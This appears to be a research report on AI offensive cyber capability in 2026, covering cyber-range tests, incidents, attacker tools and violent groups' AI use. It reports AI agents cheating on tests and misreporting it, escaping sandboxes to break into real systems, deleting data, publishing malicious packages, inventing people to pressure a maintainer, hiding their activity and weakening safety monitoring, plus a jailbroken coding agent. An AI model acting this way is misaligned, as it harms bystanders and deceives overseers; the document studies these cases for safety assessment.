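A range can reveal differences between models that single tasks miss. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on separate challenges in simulated network attacks, averaging 94% to Astra's 100%. But on the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions.

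#### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The results therefore show what the models are capable of, but AISI states that they do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network or responding to the models, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. Irregular tested evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although the newer model was better at breaking in.

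AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold. This is the most serious limitation for judging whether a model can complete an intrusion alone, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the break-in. None of the three ranges has shown a model getting into a company's network from outside and then taking it over. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests that start from outside and from a foothold.

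The mistake does not explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, assuming all three had the same head start. The models also still had a lot to do, because they had to find a route that nobody had planted.

Other features of the range could have made it easier or harder than a real network. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer openings but also less to search. The models also had no internet access. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for ability on ranges like this one, but the models could do worse against a company with an alert security team.

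#### Whether the target was hardened

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the rating, especially on the second criterion.

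Irregular's evaluation found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This finding and the model's success in every completed run of Zero Energy can both be true, because "hardened" covers a wide range of security levels. A network can follow many good practices and still lack a security team, and Zero Energy's misconfiguration made it less secure than its designers had intended. The model's success there is good evidence that standard precautions alone may not stop such a model, but weaker evidence that a model could defeat the best-protected organisations, for which Irregular's result is more relevant.

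### What 12 out of 12 supports

A perfect record does not prove that a model always succeeds. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 90%, it would still win 12 times out of 12 in about 28% of such experiments. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a lower bound, the success rate at which a perfect record would be so lucky that it would happen only 5% of the time. With p as the success rate:

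p^12 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on Zero Energy at least 78% of the time (the one-sided 95% lower bound), if the runs were independent and the conditions stayed the same. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower bound of 76%, which would fall to 66% if the interrupted twelfth run counted as a failure.

All these figures are about one network. Running the model 12 times on Zero Energy shows how consistent it is there, but provides only one example of a network it can take over. If Zero Energy were a random pick from all company networks, rather than a test designed by AISI, the same calculation with a single success would give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/1), or 5%, for the share of networks on which the model would succeed. The true share could be far higher, but testers could show that only by using more networks, with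 different designs and weaknesses.

AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the 12 wins do not show that OpenAI's models are better at intrusion than Anthropic's or Google's. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range later.

### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC helped AISI with the range, so it is not a detached observer, but it also knows British organisations' defences better than most outsiders do.

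KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result a significant step up in capability, while warning readers not to take it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise the networks of some British organisations, especially those that do not meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two official security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

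The NCSC does not say how large that proportion is. Its reasoning is plausible, because a model that can take over a network built with standard precautions should often be able to take over one without them. The reasoning is weakest where it extends from a simulation to a working company, because there the model would usually have to break in first and somebody might notice. Detection helps only if defenders act before the intruder has finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took less than a day.

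The NCSC therefore advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, install security updates within hours instead of days, and replace old systems that nobody can update or monitor. It acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

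Real attacks had not yet matched the test results when the NCSC published its annual report in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, saw a "real prospect" of such a rise. He was more concerned about the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities than about any new kind of attack. Software makers were already fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may have been fixing flaws quickly enough, attackers may not yet have had the best models, or some intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

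## How hard models pursue the goals they are given

The third condition in the warning about violent groups is that an agent pursues the group's aim "aggressively", which can mean working for a long time, trying again after failing, or disregarding limits. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for about 15 hours before it took over the network. Tests and accidents in 2026 produced evidence on all three behaviours, but nearly all of it comes from agents working for AI developers and safety testers.

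### Long effort

AISI measures sustained effort indirectly, by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish. A task's length is an estimate of how long an expert would need to finish it. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates on the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

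To find a trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which reliably finished eight-hour tasks, about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

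The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and few people have been timed on them.

A time horizon counts the hours a person would need for a task, so it is also an imperfect measure of a model's effort. A model may finish an "eight-hour" task much faster. Horizons can also grow because models become more skilled, even if they use their skills no more fully than before. Everitt and colleagues drew this distinction between skill and its use with their block-building tasks. Better evidence that agents keep going comes from the accidents described below, in which single runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and one agent took nearly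 1,900 actions.

How long an agent keeps working also depends on how much computing its user pays for. Testers count this in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, because without a cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI's research paper on its first two cyber ranges found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with recent models gaining the most. AISI later found that raising such caps also changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so any doubling time holds only for the token budget used to measure it.

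Ten times the computing produced at most 59% more progress, a small gain for the extra computing. But buying more computing takes no skill, and the sums can be small. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. Someone with no hacking experience could buy this kind of persistence if they had access to the model.

### Breaking the rules of a test

Repeated attempts are harmless if the agent stays within its instructions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines how often models fail to do so. The tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, each with rules about what the models could attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it took a shortcut to the goal by breaking a rule or going outside the task's scope. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

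All five models tried it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because another AI model did the checking and may have missed some attempts. They also mix serious and trivial conduct, since both searching the internet for the answer and attacking the computer that runs the test count as cheating.

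More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that how often a model cheats depends a good deal on the details of its training, including the training meant to keep it within its instructions. If so, the next generation of models will not necessarily cheat more or less often than current ones.

In one test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

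AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They may have misunderstood the rules in some cases, but a user still could not rely on the agent's own account of what it had done.

### Reaching real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, the models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety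 incident".

Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four cases, Claude had much the same instructions, which were to solve a capture-the-flag puzzle set in a fictional scenario. The prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies to public versions.

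Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target and failed. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user's account. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 mistook the same company for its target in all four runs of this test.

An unreleased research model was trying to find hidden text on a machine when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched elsewhere, decided after long deliberation that the internet was a replica, and broke into outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

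Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company and exposed login details, which the model used to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

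The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations in the first three cases, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found the January case only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. Such cases were therefore rare, but most of the models in those records presumably had no open route to the internet, so the totals don't reliably show how often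 a model with such a route would use it.

AISI's case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one evaluation, in which seven models were asked to solve a cyber range over a total of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

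In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention.

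On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. The behaviour had been going on for three days. Besides the agents' persistence, AISI blames the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, faulty instructions that made the task appear to have no permitted solution. It also says that nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because that had not seemed necessary. But AISI adds that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

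Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts in the two organisations' tests succeeded.

### Recklessness or over-persistence

Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they were offline. It withdrew this explanation in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

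In October, OpenAI suggested a milder explanation for two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It said they could be "benign" over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation. An over-persistent agent pursues only its assigned task and fails to recognise when it should stop. If that is the only problem, a clear instruction or a permitted way out should be enough to stop it.

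Anthropic's experiments provide a partial test of over-persistence. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the recorded runs, changed some of the information they saw, and used simulated responses to see what they would do next. When the research model's instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, it gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of replays. This fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. These results fit over-persistence well, as do the early Opus 4.6's eight attempts to quit.

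Mythos 5 fits less well. When Anthropic showed it evidence from its own run one piece at a time, it judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers then added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. It wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

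Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report similar experiments on the AISI case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. It continued the attack in every sample, even under conditions where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They describe its thinking as "motivated reasoning". Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said that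 an attack would cause harm.

These replays probably overstate how readily a model would begin such an attack, because they start from a record of one already under way. The wording of the question also mattered. When Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The deception in AISI's case is another reason to doubt the word "benign". Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's own review of the case found severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task, since nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. That is plausible, so over-persistence may well be the cause. But an agent that invents people to get its code accepted has done something worse than failing to stop. The same agent can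 be both over-persistent and reckless, since the first term describes why it carries on and the second describes how little the consequences restrain it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In July Anthropic took some comfort from the research model, which had stopped by itself on recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance, then after 130 actions the chance that it had stopped would be:

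1 − 0.945^13 ≈ 52%

But if its decisions were closely linked, a model that did not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unsanctioned attacks on software that other people rely on. Both findings may be right, because a model can improve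 on average and get worse in one kind of situation.

### Whether a violent group would gain

OpenAI says a model like GPT-6 Astra could cause serious harm either because malicious people use it or because it takes unauthorised action itself. The 2026 cases are of the second kind, in which agents went too far in trying to complete legitimate exercises set by their operators. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had any goal beyond the task. Nobody in these tests asked a model to help a violent cause, so they provide no direct evidence of how it would respond to such a request.

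The evidence from these cases is partly reassuring. Models often went ahead after concluding that their targets were simulated or had agreed to take part, and some stopped when the researchers removed that excuse, which suggests that those models were not completely indifferent to harming real people. However, the measure that stopped Opus 4.7 entirely was a note from its operator, which a violent group would have no reason to write. Anthropic also observed in July that whether a model acts well depends on its understanding of its situation, and in these cases that understanding was often wrong.

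If a group did get an agent to accept its task, the agent's persistence in looking for another way in after the first one failed could partly make up for the group's lack of skilled hackers. A group indifferent to bystanders would also care less than a company does about damage to the wrong people.

But the overreach in Anthropic's four cases did little to advance the tasks. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing a second package, Opus 4.7 lost access to a company that had nothing to do with its task, the research model stopped, and the early Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens. A group with a particular target would have paid for many hours of work against somebody else. It would also struggle to direct such an agent, if reminders stop working within a few turns, and to find out afterwards what the agent had done.

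It is harder to judge whether overreach would expose the group. AISI's agent attracted attention from a security team and a maintainer, and it left public messages for other agents. Even a group that intends to claim responsibility needs secrecy until the attack is over. But the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and the January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months even though Anthropic had a complete record of it.

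## What attackers have done with AI agents so far

Attackers have deliberately used AI agents against working organisations, so their record is better evidence than tests of whether an agent can break into a real network. The three AISI cyber ranges began with the model already inside the network, and the models that attacked outside systems during tests in 2026 did so without being told to. The attackers' record is harder to interpret than test results, because an investigator usually has to work out the model's instructions and actions, which a tester would know, from whatever the attacker left behind.

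### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers jailbroke Claude Code, the company's coding agent, bypassing its safeguards. According to Just Security, they used it against about 30 targets around the world and automated 80 to 90% of the operation. Just Security calls this the first known large-scale campaign in which an AI system did most of the planning and execution.

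Anthropic wrote in its report on the campaign that people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

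Automation on this scale matters mainly because it saves labour. If the hackers spent only 10 to 20% of the time on each target that they would have needed without AI, the same team could handle many more targets:

20% of the time: 1 / 0.20 = 5 times as many targets

10% of the time: 1 / 0.10 = 10 times as many targets

This assumes that "80 to 90%" is a share of working time and that the remainder includes checking Claude's results. If it is a share of steps, the time saved could be much smaller, because an agent takes many small steps quickly and people may have done the slow ones themselves.

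*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what set this group apart from other hackers who misused Claude. The group used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of less dangerous users. The difference was the software it had built around Claude Code, which let the agent carry an operation from one stage to the next and decide for itself what to do. The agent did most of the work, but only after skilled people had set it up. A violent group would have needed people with similar skills in 2025.

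Anthropic ran the model, so it could see what the hackers asked for and what Claude did in response. Few investigators of a cyberattack have such direct evidence of how much was automated. Outsiders cannot read those records, so they rely on Anthropic for both the percentage and the attribution to China.

### What banned users wanted from Claude

The espionage campaign was unusual. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. Each method counts separately, even if the user never attacked anyone, so the total is not the number of attacks.

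| What the user got Claude to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this activity is preparation. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network, which an intruder must do to take it over. Although 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, most of those seem to have used it as a programmer would, rather than letting it run an attack.

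The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with three components:

risk score = threat posed by the user + model's contribution to the harm + actual or potential impact

The researchers added the components instead of multiplying them so that a missing component would not reduce the whole score to zero. A user who got working malware out of Claude but had no known victim could still score fairly high. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, and they say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

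The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers think better detection may explain part of this, but they also saw more users of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations.

Skill was a poor guide to risk. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, its correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). That should worry anyone who assumes violent groups are harmless because they lack hackers. However, the finding shows only that less skilled people got worrying help, not that they used it to break into anything.

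The study is also limited to Anthropic's users, and the researchers kept only accounts whose activities they knew in enough detail. It therefore leaves out anyone who used another company's model or escaped Anthropic's notice. The data end in March 2026, four months before the release of ARTEX, an attack tool that the FBI warned about that autumn.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a widespread attack in February 2026 by a person with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. AI helped this person attack on a larger scale, but the devices were also poorly protected, with weak passwords and no second login check. The GAO relied on industry reports for the case and does not name the attacker.

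### Google's "first" automated attack

Google's threat researchers investigate intrusions as well as misuse of Google's own models. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. There is no suggestion that an AI agent ran the attack.

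In September 2026, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported one. The company had found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet, along with data taken from victims. The system used several AI models to attack web software automatically, through flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

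Most of the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but named no group or state. The language of the comments doesn't show motive, and it is weak evidence of identity because an operator can copy code that another person wrote.

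Otto describes every stage of the intrusion as automated, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". That meets the first condition for the warning about violent groups and at least part of the second. A person had still built or obtained the system, set it up and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The case does not prove that an agent chose a victim, took over its network and achieved some larger aim alone.

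The same server also held a script for removing rival attackers' access. That seems more typical of someone who makes money from hacked websites than of someone with a cause, but it's only a hint.

Google found this operation through an exposed server, which gave investigators far more information than a victim's logs would have. But only careless attackers leave a server exposed, so this method is biased toward finding them, and the case doesn't show how common better-run operations are. Because the system used both commercial models and models on the attacker's own machines, no AI developer could have seen the whole operation in its records, whereas Anthropic could in the Claude Code case.

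The evidence so far suggests that attackers' AI agents are less capable than the word "autonomous" implies. After the makers of a web programming language fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and they were probably AI-generated. In other intrusions, including one in the US aerospace sector, attackers used agents only for individual steps. Google also finds that agents running without restrictions leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

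Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. This is some evidence that real attacks had begun to catch up with the test results. Around the time of the NCSC's annual review, experts were still reporting that they had not. But the August figure covers only one month and includes zero-days that people found without AI.

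Google also has a commercial interest, since *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the findings alongside the company's own AI security product. This may be a reason to discount phrases such as "a significant threshold", but not to doubt that the server existed.

### The FBI and CISA notices

Three days before Google's report, the FBI published a warning about ARTEX, a free tool that connects AI models to hacking software. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) traces malicious use of the tool back to at least August 2026 and lists victims in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. The developer meant it for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse.

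According to the FBI, a user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language and needs to do little after that. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (control of an account with special powers) in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to complete Zero Energy, even though it started with a foothold. The attackers presumably chose easier targets.

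These cases therefore fill a gap that AISI's ranges left, since at least some attackers got into real networks from outside with largely automated tools. They don't supply a success rate, because nobody has published the number of failed attempts. Suppose that an agent succeeds against only 1% of organisations, and that its attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 1,000 organisations will break into about 10, and the chance of at least one success is:

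1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

An agent that breaks into 1% of its targets would be very useful to a thief who can make money from any victim, but it would give a violent group a 1% chance of breaking into one particular organisation. The success stories in the FBI's notice could come from either a very good agent or a mediocre one used on a very large number of targets.

The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations. This claim matters more to the question of violent groups than anything else in the notice, but it is poorly supported there. The FBI mostly doesn't say who the attackers were, so readers have little basis for judging their skill. The FBI may have inferred the claim from how little the tool requires of its user. That is reasonable, and the February case that the GAO describes fits it, but the devices in that case were also badly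 protected.

The damage is not always clear either. The FBI reports a theft of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also reports a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service. According to the FBI's own copy of the notice, this compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. JC Post's reprint, *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead, so there could have been thousands of successful intrusions or none.

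*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 1 December 2026, covers ARTEX and similar tools. CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It says the tools let attackers work faster and go after more organisations, using the same techniques and exploiting the same flaws as before.

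*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, so their scale is unclear. Greig lists recent breaches at the Departments of Defense, the Treasury and Justice, among others, but does not tie them to AI. He also cites security firms that told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year before. AI tools may well be behind much of that rise, but the firms' figures alone cannot show it.

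On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes a "broader shift" towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and says that such campaigns have hit government, law enforcement and other sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told federal agencies to use for AI, and its use in the title does not mean that attackers have machines cleverer than people.

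News reports again went a little further than the source. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, writes that the tools automate every step, while the FBI says that attackers use them to streamline "multiple phases". ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), says that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. This account is probably closer to the truth, but nobody outside an attacker's team can easily tell how closely a person was watching, because incident responders see what happened on the victim's network, where a fast attack looks much the same whether or not someone was supervising it.

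In both notices, the stages the FBI describes run from reconnaissance to data theft. That may be all a spy or thief needs, but a group that wanted to stop a service or damage equipment would have to do more. Neither notice is evidence that an agent has done either of those things for anyone.

### Who was responsible

As of 5 December 2026, none of these public accounts links an autonomous or largely automated intrusion to a violent group. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Google blamed Russian speakers it did not identify further. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names cybercriminals and nation-states as users of ARTEX. His December article adds that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using it, and that Amazon linked Chinese hackers to a similar tool in break-ins at several Asian universities.

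Many other cases have no named culprit. The FBI announced no arrests on 5 December and did not identify the people responsible or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA named nobody either. The FBI's November notice referred to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", which may or may not include violent groups. Guru and colleagues anonymised their 832 accounts and did not say how many, if any, belonged to such groups.

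The absence of a named violent group is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that investigators had identified the culprits in ten cases chosen at random, and that none was a violent group. With s as the true share of cases that violent groups caused, the highest share that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

(1 − s)^10 = 0.05

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The identified cases are too few to rule out that violent groups cause a quarter of these attacks. A share that high seems implausible, but that judgement has to rest on what else is known about such groups. The cases are also not a random sample, because investigators are more likely to recognise state-backed groups they have followed for years than a newcomer.

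A group that shut down a public service to frighten people would have good reason to claim responsibility, so the lack of a credible claim is fairly good evidence against such attacks. It is much weaker evidence against secret spying or fundraising. The FBI calls the South Korean bank thefts "financially motivated", which leaves open what the thieves meant to do with the money.

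## What violent groups have done with AI

No public account of an intrusion run by an AI agent involves a violent group, but violent groups do use AI. Until 2026, researchers knew about this mainly from what members posted on forums and messaging apps, and most of those posts were propaganda or recruitment material. On 10 July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study based on interviews with former members of Boko Haram.

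### The interviews with former Boko Haram members

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement whose insurgency in Nigeria began in 2009. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

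Juelich talked to former members of both groups. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-eastern Nigeria. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says she had worked on the group for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

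News reports give different dates for the interviews. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The study covers earlier use of AI, in 2023 and 2024, though one former fighter could describe 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which includes an interview with Juelich.

The former members said that both factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The factions used them for help with weapons and explosives, planning and logistics, and keeping their activities secret. They also asked for advice during operations and used chatbots afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Some questions, such as those about repairing vehicles, would have been unremarkable from anyone else. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial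 intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" that helped the group with whatever problem came up.

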